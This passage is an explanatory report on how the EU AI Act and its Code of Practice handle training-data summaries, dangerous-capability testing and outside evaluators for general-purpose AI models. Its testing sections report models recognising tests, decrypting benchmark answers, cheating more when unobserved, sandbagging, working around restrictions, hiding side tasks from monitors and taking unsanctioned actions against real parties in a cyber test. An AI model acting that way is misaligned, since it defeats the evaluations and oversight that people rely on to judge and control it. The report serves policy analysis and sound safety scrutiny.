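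Companies do know their models' architecture, size and compute, but have chosen to keep them secret. In its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld the model's size, hardware, training compute and dataset construction, citing competition and safety. Confidential filing removes most of that difficulty, because a provider can enter the figures in a form and keep it on its own servers until it receives a request. The AI Office can then compare the figures with the company's account of whether its model falls in the upper tier. The public learns nothing, and outsiders can't tell whether a provider has filled in the form.

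Energy figures and data provenance take more work. In August 2025 Google published an estimate of the energy used by a typical text request to its Gemini apps, which shows that companies can produce such figures, but the estimate excludes training. A developer knows which datasets it downloaded but may not know where their contents came from, and it can't pass on records that its suppliers never kept. One audit of datasets on Hugging Face and GitHub, two sites where developers share models and code, found that over 70 per cent lacked licence information. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) cites that audit among several showing that information relevant to the Act is often missing or incomplete.

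### Public disclosure has been falling

The most systematic measure of what developers disclose is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have produced since 2023. "Foundation model" means roughly the same as "general-purpose model". The first edition used public information to score ten companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, and the companies could contest their scores before publication. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the EU's lawmakers drew on that edition when they wrote the transparency requirements for general-purpose models.

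In the latest edition, from December 2025, 13 companies scored an average of just under 41 out of 100, compared with 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, which shows that a high score was achievable. Stanford (2025) named training data and environmental impact among the weakest areas, and these two also need the most new work under Annex XI.

Some of the fall comes from the researchers revising their indicators and adding companies that disclose little. But established companies also scored lower than the year before. Mistral AI lost 37 points, Meta 29 and OpenAI 14, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. Among the six companies in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI fell from the top two places in 2023 to the bottom two in 2025, while Anthropic rose from fifth to second.

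Companies also participated less. In 2024, 14 of them prepared transparency reports for the researchers. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* records that only seven did in 2025, and that the researchers had to write the other six reports themselves, including those for Anthropic, Mistral AI and xAI.

All 13 models in the 2025 edition, including Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, came out before the Act's duties began to apply that August. Because the index reflects voluntary practice just before then, it is a poor test of compliance with the law. It also credits only what companies publish, so a company could keep complete documentation for the AI Office and still score badly.

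### The training-data summary

The Code does not cover the training-data summary, which even open-source providers must publish using the AI Office's template. Signing the Code is therefore not evidence that a company has published one.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the template's three sections. The first identifies the provider and model and gives the types of training content, with the size of each in broad ranges. The second lists the data sources: public datasets, private datasets, material scraped from websites, user data, synthetic data (text or images that another model generated) and any other sources. The third covers how the provider respected copyright opt-outs and removed illegal content.

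Providers must name the large public datasets they used. If they scraped websites, they must also name their crawlers (the programs that collect web pages automatically), give the period of collection, and list the top 10 per cent of the domains they scraped, ranked by the amount of content taken. Small and medium-sized companies must list only the top 5 per cent or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

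The provider must publish the summary by the time the model goes on the EU market, both on its website and wherever else it distributes the model. If the provider trains the model on further data, it must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant. One summary can cover several models if its contents would be identical for each and it names them all. A provider that fails to publish a summary can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

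The Commission required different levels of detail for different sources to protect trade secrets. Several groups thought it had conceded too much. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* welcomed the template's coverage of every stage of training, but objected that it used broad ranges instead of the precise dataset sizes Open Future had proposed. The European Federation of Journalists, a federation of journalists' trade unions, headlined its complaint *European Commission caves in to Big Tech to the detriment of authors*.

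The template's size ranges are coarse. Maynard, who has compiled published summaries into a dataset, reports in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal* that there are only three ranges for text, with cut-offs at 1 billion and 10 trillion tokens. Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Hugging Face's SmolLM3, which has only 3 billion parameters, are both in the top range. Maynard also points out that the tick boxes show which types of source a developer used but not how much of each, so a company that licensed a single archive ticks the same box as one that licensed nearly everything. Nobody audits the answers before publication. There is no central register of summaries, so finding one can take considerable research.

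### From no summaries to thin ones

In December 2025, four months after the duty to publish took effect, Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* reported that OpenAI, Google and Mistral AI had released GPT-5, Gemini 3 and the Mistral 3 models, respectively, without summaries on the official template. Google's model card did list categories of data, but one of them, data the company "acquires or generates in the course of its business operations", could cover almost anything the company does.

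Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz then looked for every public summary and had found five by 12 January 2026, as they report in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026). Four passed their assessment, including those from Hugging Face and the Swiss AI Initiative, a public research effort. Microsoft's summary for one of its small Phi models failed. In March, the same researchers' *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026) reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI still had no summaries to assess.

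Some of those companies may have thought that the grace period for older models covered them. Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data* reports that the Commission was still working out whether newer models had immediate obligations. Even so, six months after the law began requiring a short form about training data for new models, companies that had published long safety testing reports for years were not producing one. Frontier developers were therefore not yet complying with this duty for any new model outside the grace period.

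Developers published many summaries as enforcement approached. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), from the group at Trinity College Dublin where two of the three researchers work, counted 39 on 7 August. The lab's running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, later reached 80, of which the lab had graded 64. In August the lab could find a summary from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax, but it has since found others from DeepSeek, ByteDance and Tencent.

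These are some of its grades, with A+ the highest and F the lowest.

| Developer | Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleias | Baguettotron and Monad | A+ | A+ |
| Swiss AI Initiative | Apertus | A | A+ |
| Amazon | Nova 2 Lite | C+ | C+ |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | C+ | C |
| Mistral AI | Mistral Large 3 | C | C |
| xAI | Grok 4.5 | C | C |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5.1 / Fable 5.1 | C | D+ |
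| Meta | Muse Spark | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V4 | D+ | D+ |
| Microsoft | Phi-4 | D | F |

The lab grades each summary against 242 measures. The transparency grade reflects whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct. The usefulness grade reflects how easily people can find and understand the information, and whether they could act on it, for example by enforcing a copyright. The researchers set these standards themselves, based on the Act and the Commission's explanatory notice, so a D+ does not mean that a company broke the law. The lab also cannot compare a summary with the actual training data, so a company that gave clear, specific but false answers might still score well.

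Some of the faults need little interpretation, however. In August the AI Accountability Lab found that no provider had named the websites it crawled, although the template requires a list of domains. Most developers said they had used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but didn't give the version. Common Crawl regularly issues new versions, so a publisher can't tell from the name alone whether the version a developer used included its pages.

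Mistral AI's summary did not identify its crawlers, which website owners need to know to block them. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Code's copyright chapter separately commits signatories to publish information about their crawlers, and that the AI Office discussed this commitment with them in July. Microsoft wrote that it "may" take certain steps to filter illegal content, so readers could not tell whether it had. xAI's section on illegal content did not mention removing child sexual abuse material.

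The lab also had trouble finding the documents. OpenAI had put its summary on a general help page about the Act, away from its model documentation. Google used one document for a whole family of models, even where their training differed considerably, while Anthropic and Mistral AI wrote separate ones.

The running list includes 46 models that, in the lab's preliminary view, should have a summary but apparently don't. Fourteen are Google's, six Anthropic's and four OpenAI's. IBM also has four, despite its high score of 95 in the transparency index.

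Some of the 46 will have a good explanation. The list includes Claude Opus 4.1, which Anthropic released on 5 August 2025, three days after the duty began. If Anthropic derived it from the same pre-training run as Claude Opus 4, which came out that May, the Commission would treat the two as one model and the deadline would be August 2027. The lab raises a similar doubt about GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI published a summary for a sister model, Luna, and might not need another if Sol is a derivative. OpenAI could settle the question by listing the models each summary covers, as the Commission's guidance already requires.

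### Why large developers disclose so little

Blankvoort and colleagues argue that if small open-source teams can write a good summary, well-funded companies can too. This is persuasive about the work involved, but less so about what companies lose by disclosing. Maynard notes that the developers of Apertus, SmolLM3 and the Polish model Bielik report using no user data or commercially licensed data and doing no crawling of their own. They trained on datasets that were already public, so they had few secrets to give away. By contrast, OpenAI and Meta both report training on user data, and large developers run their own crawlers.

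Developers also face lawsuits. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case over pirated books, and Reddit has sued it over the alleged scraping of users' comments. Future claimants could use a detailed list of sources as evidence. Orr thinks copyright litigation has given developers a reason to keep their datasets opaque. The AI Accountability Lab noticed that none of the summaries it read mentioned the data sources at issue in current lawsuits.

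A similar law took effect in California in January 2026. It requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data under twelve headings. xAI challenged it in court, arguing that it violates the US Constitution by forcing the company to give up trade secrets and compelling it to speak. A federal court rejected the challenge in March 2026, and xAI is appealing, according to Orr. OpenAI did publish a disclosure under the law, but it lists only public internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic data, and human-labelled and user data, which would be true of many of its competitors.

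The trade-secret argument has some force, because a company's mix of sources and the way it filters them can be a commercial advantage. These interests explain why the EU template has ranges instead of exact quantities, and why the AI Office gets details that the public doesn't. But the Commission weighed them when it wrote the template and still required crawler names and a list of domains, so it has already rejected trade secrecy as a reason to omit those items. In August, Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that many developers had given only cursory information about their data or none, and that the Commission had contacted those who had not published the form.

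Orr doubts that longer lists would help much, because knowing that a dataset includes a website doesn't explain why the developer chose it, how its crawler selected pages, or how anyone could contest the choice. This has some merit, but a photographer who wants to know whether a company copied her website would still prefer the list. Annex XI requires providers to record how they selected their data and why they made their main design choices, so the explanation Orr wants may often exist in a file that only regulators can request.

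### References to the Act on Hugging Face

Thousands of companies and individuals besides the frontier developers share models on Hugging Face, the largest platform for distributing them. Each repository can have a card, a page that describes its contents, which would be a natural place to document compliance. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues collected more than 4.2 million cards, along with a million discussions and 73 million descriptions of changes, from repositories created up to 2 September 2026. They searched for mentions of the Act by name or number, and two people classified the matches by hand.

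Researchers found 1,394 cards that referred to the EU AI Act, or about one in 3,000. Of these, 1,012 described models, and 94 per cent of those contained a short statement about compliance or responsibility. Some owners declared that their model complied, while others said that users in the EU were responsible for compliance. The researchers concluded that the statements dealt more with who was responsible than with how anyone had met the requirements.

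The figure of one in 3,000 makes compliance look worse than it is. Hugging Face hosts many small, specialised or lightly modified models that fall outside Chapter V, as well as datasets and demonstrations, and open-source providers below the systemic-risk tier are exempt from most of the documentation. The search would also have missed any card that contained everything the law requires but didn't mention the law. Still, about a third of the model repositories had no card at all, and the researchers suspect that some owners wrongly assume that posting a model on the platform is enough to qualify for the open-source exemption.

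In nine cards, owners claimed that the Act, or part of it, did not apply. One mistook the Commission's indicative figure of 10^23 FLOP for a limit in the Act itself. In the discussions, the owner of two older image generators, Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1, said it had retired them partly in anticipation of the Act's requirements. Users alleged violations in 15 discussions, mostly over missing licences, copyright or data governance. One user started ten of these discussions, and in three of the ten, other people reported that user for spam.

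## How a model's dangerous capabilities must be tested

The technical file for a systemic-risk model has an extra part where the provider documents the evaluations and adversarial testing that Article 55(1)(a) of the EU AI Act requires.

Section 2 of Annex XI to the EU AI Act requires the provider to describe its evaluation strategies in detail, including the results, the criteria and metrics, and its method for identifying limitations. Where applicable, the provider must also describe any adversarial testing by its own staff or outsiders, how it adapted the model through fine-tuning and alignment training, and how the software components fit together. Evaluations can be based on public protocols and tools or on other methods, so a company can use tests it built itself if it describes them.

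Neither text tells a company which dangers to test for or how hard to try. The Code's safety chapter does both.

### From a list of risks to an estimate

Under the Code, a signatory carries out a full risk assessment before it places a model on the market. It also runs lighter tests, such as automated question sets, at points it chooses during development and afterwards. The Code's quality rules for evaluations apply only to the full assessment.

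The assessment starts with a list of possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code's examples range from major accidents to concentration of power. The signatory works out which of these count as systemic under the Act. Four risks stay on the list whatever it concludes, and the European Commission's text defines them roughly as follows:

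- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks: the model enables an attack or accident, for instance by making such weapons much easier for non-experts to obtain or use.
- Loss of control: people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. This could happen if a model deceives its overseers, copies itself or builds better AI systems on its own.
- Cyber offence: the model enables large, sophisticated attacks, for instance by finding flaws in software and writing the code to exploit them.
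- Harmful manipulation: the model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers, particularly in long conversations where people don't notice the influence.

For each risk, the signatory writes scenarios of how the harm could happen. In one, a criminal gang with ordinary programming skills might use the model to break into hospital networks. The signatory then gathers background facts that don't depend on the model, using incident databases, research papers, forecasts and expert interviews. For the hospital scenario, these facts might show how often hospitals suffer such attacks and what a gang of that kind can already do.

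The Code lets signatories choose their test methods, as long as the methods suit the model and the risk. They can use exam questions to test what a model knows, or give it a practice network to see whether it can carry out a break-in. In a human uplift study, researchers measure how much better people do at a task with the model than without it. Researchers can also train a model to have a dangerous trait, such as deceiving its overseers, and check whether their tests detect it. Signatories must include some open-ended testing, because a fixed set of tasks covers only the dangers its designers thought of.

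After a model breaks into a practice network, the company must still estimate the probability and severity of harm at the hospital. These depend on how many gangs would try, how often the safeguards would stop them and how quickly hospitals would recover. Tests of the model alone can't determine most of these factors. The Code accepts estimates in numbers or in words, such as "moderate". Using words is probably more honest when the data are this limited, but two companies can both write "low" and mean quite different things.

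The signatory records all this in the Model Report, including how it ran and scored each evaluation, what it did to bring out the model's full ability, and how the model's scores compare with people's, where that comparison makes sense. It must attach at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that the AI Office can judge the model's behavior for itself. It must also compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk from the model at full ability. Whether the signatory may then release the model depends on the risk tiers in its Framework.

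### What the quality rules guard against

Appendix 3 of the safety chapter sets rules for the evaluations in the full assessment. Most of the mistakes these rules are meant to prevent make a model seem safer than it is, and a company close to a release date has little commercial reason to look for them.

Evaluations must have internal validity, which means the result is accurate for the conditions of the test. A small sample can undermine this validity. Suppose a model fails a hacking task 30 times in a row. If its true success rate were 10 per cent, the chance of 30 failures would be 0.9^30, or about 4 per cent. If the true rate were 5 per cent, the chance would be 0.95^30, or about 21 per cent. The failures therefore make a 10 per cent success rate unlikely, but they don't rule out a rate of 5 per cent.

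Leaked answers also threaten internal validity. *BrowseComp* tests how well models find obscure information on the web, and some of its answers have reached the web through papers, blog posts and code-sharing sites. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised the test and decrypted its answers. A score obtained that way doesn't measure research skill. The Code suggests keeping test data out of training and inspecting the records of test runs in detail.

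External validity means that the result is a fair guide to what happens outside the test. Breaking into an undefended practice network, for example, is weak evidence that a model could break into the network of a hospital with a security team. The company can show that it has allowed for this by documenting how the test differs from real conditions. The results must also be reproducible, meaning that other researchers using the same data, code and conditions would get consistent results. This guards against scores that depend on choices the company never reported. A company can show reproducibility through peer review or replication by outsiders, or by giving the AI Office its test data and code in confidence.

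The Code also requires state-of-the-art elicitation. Elicitation is the effort made in a test, through tools, prompts, fine-tuning or extra computation, to bring out a model's full ability. Even the number of attempts makes a large difference. If a model succeeds with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, then

chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k

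A model that succeeds on 5 per cent of attempts has a 23 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 5 attempts, a 46 per cent chance in 12, and a 92 per cent chance in 50. The 5 per cent figure therefore greatly understates the danger if an attacker can easily retry.

Testers must elicit the model's capabilities at least as well as the misusers in the company's scenarios could. If the gang in the hospital scenario could fine-tune the model on hacking exercises, it is not enough to test the model only by asking a chatbot questions. The tests must also reflect how people are likely to use the model. A company that expects customers to run its model inside coding agents should test it with similar tools. Testers must minimise the risk of sandbagging too, which is when a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could.

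If a company's case for release depends on its safeguards, it must test those too, including against jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around the safeguards) and fine-tuning intended to remove them. Otherwise, the company could rely on a filter that a determined user can bypass.

The Code also requires evaluation teams to have both technical skill and knowledge of the risk they are testing, since a good programmer may not notice that a model's laboratory instructions would fail. Its examples of suitable qualifications are a relevant PhD, three years' work in the field, and having designed a widely used test. Teams need enough computing power for long and repeated runs, and engineers to find software bugs that artificially lower the model's scores.

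Testers also need suitable access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. Many developers make a "helpful-only" version, which they have not trained to refuse harmful requests. Without it, testers may mistake a refusal for inability. But testing without safeguards has risks. When Britain's AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5 with its cyber safeguards off and internet access on, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

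The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of an appropriate testing time for most risks and methods. With less time, teams may be unable to adapt a test to a new model or find out why a run failed. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had access to Claude Mythos 5.1 for 10 business days before its release. The 20 days are not a fixed minimum, and METR was making a preliminary assessment of a single area, AI research and development. But the same rule entitles outside testers to adequate time, so giving them half the example period needs some justification.

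### What eight developers reported about elicitation

In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, compared what eight developers had reported about elicitation with the Code's rule and found relevant methods at three of them.

| Developer and model | Extra attempts or computation | Tools and scaffolding | Helpful-only version |
|---|---|---|---|
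| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Five attempts in a virology test; longer reasoning; flexible limits in cyber tests | Weapons and cyber tests | Weapons tests |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Twelve attempts in hacking tests; repeated runs in tests of AI research | Tools in cyber tests; scaffolding "where relevant" | Used, but tests not named |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 to 50 attempts in cyber tests; 50 retries in tests for deception | Cyber, AI research and deception tests | None listed |
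| Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

Scaffolding is software around a model that lets it plan, use tools and work through a task in many steps. The three companies and the other five differ widely on basic information, such as whether a model had one attempt or fifty. Without that information, a reader can't tell what the model's score means.

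Still, the comparison doesn't show that the five companies broke the law. A company may use methods that it describes only to the AI Office. Several of the models, including Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1, came out before the duties began to apply. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba are not signatories, and xAI signed only after releasing Grok 4. The three companies that reported methods, meanwhile, may not have used enough of them. OpenAI said that it applied custom training and scaffolding where relevant, but didn't specify where that was.

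Anthropic has since extended some of these methods. In 2025 the institute listed Anthropic as using helpful-only versions only in its weapons tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, from September, reports using a helpful-only version to test the planning of influence campaigns. Each section also states which version of the model Anthropic tested. A comparison from 2025 is now weak evidence of what the other developers do or don't do, because most of them have released new generations of models.

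### Checking the card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2

Anthropic released its latest models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November 2026. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong protections against misuse in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser protections, and organisations must apply to use it.

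The system card covers both. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a critical commentary, goes through the card section by section and quotes its biology results at length. METR has also published its own contribution. Together with the cards for earlier Claude models, these sources allow a check against the Code's main rules.

| The Code's rule | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Assess all four risks | Sections on biological threats, cyber, alignment and malicious influence campaigns | Met in outline; radiological and nuclear tests not visible |
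| Internal and external validity | Expert teams worked on extended biology tasks, but the main measures of the model's help are estimates | Partly met |
| Reproducibility | A company can give test data and code to the AI Office in confidence | Not visible |
| Elicitation to match misusers and expected use | Biology teams used Mythos, with its looser safeguards, but had trouble with products and tools | Partly met |
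| Minimise deception in tests | Anthropic measured how often awareness of a test shaped the model's choices, but apparently not how much it changed the results | Partly met |
| Test the safeguards | Section on prompt injection; the 5.1 card also describes internal and external attacks on the cyber safeguards | At least partly met |
| Qualified teams, enough time and computation | Readers have to take the company's word for these | Not visible |
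| Estimate probability and severity | A verbal rating for misalignment; a capability threshold for biology | Partly met |
| Five random samples from each evaluation | These go to the AI Office in the Model Report | Not visible |

"Not visible" doesn't mean "not done". A system card is a public document, and the AI Office may have received all the missing items.

For the first row, the 5.1 card has headings for chemical and biological tests but none for radiological or nuclear ones, and Mowshowitz's outline of the 5.2 card shows only biological threats. Anthropic may report radiological and nuclear tests elsewhere or not publish them, since information about nuclear weapons is often classified. The Code allows tests on harmless substitutes for classified material.

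The biology results show why several rules are only partly met. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2 with two groups of 16 participants, one working on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and the other on rare earths. Graders estimated that reproducing the participants' submissions without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for submissions made with the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. Thirteen participants in the bacteriophage group and 14 in the rare earths group said they could not have completed the task within 16 hours without the model.

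This kind of exercise is much closer to real misuse than a multiple-choice exam, so its results are more likely to apply outside the test. But the 15 days are a grader's guess about something that didn't happen, and participants may misjudge how they would have done without the model. Giving the same task to similar teams without the model would measure the difference directly.

The teams also had significant operational problems, which Anthropic attributed partly to its products and tools and not necessarily to the model's ability. The Code requires engineering support because such faults can make a model look less capable than it is. To its credit, Anthropic disclosed the problems, but readers can't tell how much better the teams would have done without them.

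No submission has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic concluded that the model is highly capable at reviewing literature and running computational analyses, but poor at judging which ideas are new and which technical details matter. It therefore classified the model as below its threshold for helping to develop novel weapons. Mowshowitz agrees with that decision but objects that Anthropic hasn't made clear what score would have crossed the threshold. This is a strong objection, because without a figure fixed in advance, a company can keep deciding that each modest improvement falls just short.

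Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic should have treated the model as having crossed its threshold for AI research, which falls under loss of control because a model that improves AI systems could escape human direction. A few days before the release, METR had estimated that AI was speeding up research and development inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Anthropic's earlier position, in its September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, was that its internal measures showed no sustained doubling in the pace of development attributable to AI. METR's estimate of 1.9 is too close to a doubling to settle the matter for either side.

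METR (2026) tested Mythos 5.2 separately and found that it was substantially better than Fable 5.1 at tasks with checkable answers. METR thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research and development, but was uncertain. Its observations date from 23 September, nearly seven weeks before release, and concern a snapshot that METR calls "Model 3 Early" in its later report. Any training that Anthropic did after that snapshot would make the test weaker evidence about the model that customers received.

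### No agreed protocols

Article 55 refers to standardised protocols, but without harmonised standards, companies build their own tests or run shared ones under different conditions. In the Future of Life Institute's comparison, Anthropic allowed 5 attempts in its virology test, OpenAI allowed 12 in its hacking tests, and Google allowed up to 50 in its hacking tests. By the formula above, going from 5 to 50 attempts could alone raise a model's score from 23 to 92 per cent on tasks of the same difficulty.

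Developers can reasonably reply that a fixed set of tests would soon be out of date. Anthropic wrote in the 5.1 card that its methods for assessing risk have to evolve as models become more capable and people use them in more settings. The Code's preamble also recognises that finding the best methods "remains an evolving challenge".

That is a good argument against a permanent list of tests, but a much weaker one against a standard way of reporting them. Companies could agree to report the number of attempts, the tools, the computing budget and the model version for every dangerous-capability test. Signatories already have to give the AI Office most of these details, so a common format would mainly help it compare models from different companies.

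### Tests that wear out

A test can rule out a dangerous ability only if the model fails it. If a model passes nearly every task, its score sets a lower limit on its ability but not an upper one. METR (2026) ran into this problem in June 2026, when it tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. It had hoped to set a quick upper limit on the model's ability but could not, and wrote that it would need to develop more hard tasks to do so by testing alone.

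METR still judged that Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It based this partly on the trend in earlier models and on information from Anthropic. When it assessed Mythos 5.1 in September, METR relied mainly on such evidence. Anthropic supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire and made an employee available for an interview, and METR added a few tests of its own. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), a METR study of public models, reported that these abilities were getting harder to measure.

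The evidence about one risk is thus shifting from tests that outsiders can run to information that the developer gives them. This doesn't make the conclusions wrong, and a developer's internal records may well be more informative than another coding test. But it makes the Code's rules on reproducibility more important, because an outsider can repeat a benchmark far more easily than an interview.

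Developers can respond by building harder tests. In Anthropic's exercise with expert teams, the best feasibility score was 3 out of 10, which leaves plenty of room to measure improvement. But such exercises are slow and expensive, and the two scenarios had only 16 participants each. Under the Code, new developments that seriously undermine an earlier evaluation are also a reason to update the Model Report, so a signatory can't keep relying on a test after learning that it no longer works.

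### Models that recognise a test

Tests are informative only if a model behaves in them roughly as it would elsewhere. The Code lists the ability to recognise an evaluation among the possible sources of systemic risk, and its definition of deception includes detecting a test and deliberately underperforming. A model might hide its abilities in a capability test, or act better in a behavioural test than it would in real use.

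Anthropic measures how often a model's belief that it is being tested might affect its behaviour. For the 5.2 card, an investigator examined transcripts from the company's automated tests of behaviour, using tools that read a model's internal states. A judge then scored each transcript from 1 to 10 for signs that the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice. According to cheema (2026), in the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, 43 per cent of the transcripts scored 6 or higher, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1.

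cheema credits Anthropic with making a concerted effort to measure awareness, but argues that the card contains little or no estimate of how it changes the model's behaviour. A model that notices a test and then does what it would have done anyway is not much of a problem. If it would have behaved worse, the results of the whole assessment are too favourable, and a reader needs to know by how much.

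One small experiment suggests the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, another LessWrong contributor, peralice (2026), gave Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting illegitimate shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the instructions began with a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference to Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57 per cent of runs without it and 53 per cent with it. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative, and it tested only one artificial task about cheating, not a dangerous capability. Still, it shows that the experiment cheema asks for is feasible, and a company could run it on a much larger scale.

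Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its assessment that models may be aware of being tested more often than the company believes. Anthropic's published principles for Claude encourage the model to behave the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested. The company also monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1 outside tests, and found rare cases of the model working around restrictions, but no sandbagging and no long-term strategic deception.

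Monitoring real work is a good complement to testing because the model has less reason to think it is being tested, but monitoring also has limits. In the same card, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models it had tested at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and at completing hidden side tasks without detection. The company took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

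### Harmful manipulation

Developers appear to test manipulation least of the four risks that signatories must always assess. The Future of Life Institute's comparison lists no elicitation methods for manipulation at any of the eight companies. In the 5.1 card, Anthropic devotes about 16 pages to chemical and biological tests, 14 to cyber and nearly 50 to alignment, which bears on loss of control. It devotes about two pages to malicious influence campaigns and another two to election integrity, a related topic. Page counts are a crude measure, but the difference is large.

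Anthropic's main test of this risk measures how well a model can plan and run a simulated covert influence operation. A helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored in the range that the company associates with the second tier of its harmful manipulation scale. Anthropic nonetheless classified the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated, meaning that models now score too close to the top to be told apart, and because it measured performance against simulated people. Three weeks later, the company used the same kind of test on Opus 5.5 and found it slightly less capable than Mythos 5.1.

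Anthropic is right that success at persuading simulated people is poor evidence of success with real ones, and the Code's rule on external validity requires companies to take such differences seriously. But the company still has to estimate the risk, and a high score on a flawed test is no reason to assume the risk is low. The Code requires a safety margin that allows for the limits of the assessment, so an inconclusive result should make a signatory more cautious.

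Better tests are hard to design because the Code is concerned with influence on large populations and on people who don't realise they are being influenced. Researchers can't ethically test this by running a covert campaign on the public. They can measure how far a model shifts volunteers' opinions on harmless subjects, and compare the result with a skilled human persuader's. This would test the model on real people, but the company would still have to estimate the effect of using the same ability on millions of people who never agreed to take part.

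## Testing by outside evaluators

Appendix 3.5 of the Code's safety chapter requires the chapter's signatories to bring in outside evaluators in addition to testing their models themselves. The Act doesn't require this. Annex XI mentions only "internal and/or external" adversarial testing, and a provider could satisfy that wording with its own staff alone.

### What the Code asks before release

The European Commission's text requires independent external evaluators to test the model alongside the company's own teams as part of the full risk assessment. To count as independent, an evaluator must not depend on the company financially, operationally or for its management, and the company must not control its conclusions. The evaluator also needs expertise in the risk, experience evaluating models and adequate information security, and must agree to protect any trade secrets it will see.

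The company must give these evaluators adequate access, information, time and other resources, under the same rules that apply to its own testers. It may not store or analyse their inputs or the model's outputs without permission. Otherwise it could use the questions to prepare its next model for the same test.

The requirement seems to apply separately to each risk. Appendix 3.5 asks for evaluations "with regards to the systemic risk" by people with expertise in that risk, so expertise in hacking alone would not qualify a team to test for biological weapons risk. The reporting rule reads as if a company must justify itself to the AI Office only if it used no outside evaluator at all, but it would be odd if one outside test of hacking excused the company from outside tests for biological weapons.

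### When a company can go without

A company can skip outside testing for a risk if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a qualifying reference model. The reference model must either have been on the market before the Code came out in July 2025 or have passed a full assessment, with its Model Report already submitted to the AI Office. The company must also know the reference model well and have no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

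A cheaper version of a model that a company has already assessed must meet three conditions to qualify for the exception for a given risk. The company must foresee no materially different way for the new version to cause the harm. The new version must score no higher than the assessed model on quick benchmarks of general ability and of abilities specific to the risk, apart from minor gains that don't materially add to the risk. The company must also know of no other difference that would materially raise the risk. A cheaper version could well meet these conditions, but a new flagship could hardly do so, because companies sell flagships on their higher scores, and a clear gain in general ability rules out the exception for every risk.

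If the reference model loses its status, for example because new evidence shows it is dangerous, the company has six months to find another or do the work it skipped.

The other exception covers a company that can't find a qualified evaluator. It must have started looking early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, so a company that starts two weeks before launch would struggle to rely on this exception. It must then count the missing outside tests as extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The Code gives 20 business days as an example of an appropriate testing period, so a 20-day search followed by testing would take eight weeks.

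Either way, the company must explain in the Model Report how the new model and the reference model meet each criterion, or how its search met the conditions. A company that did use outside evaluators must explain why it chose them, describe the access and resources it gave them, and attach any available reports, as far as confidentiality agreements allow. It can also have the evaluators tell the AI Office directly what access they had.

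### Access and protection after release

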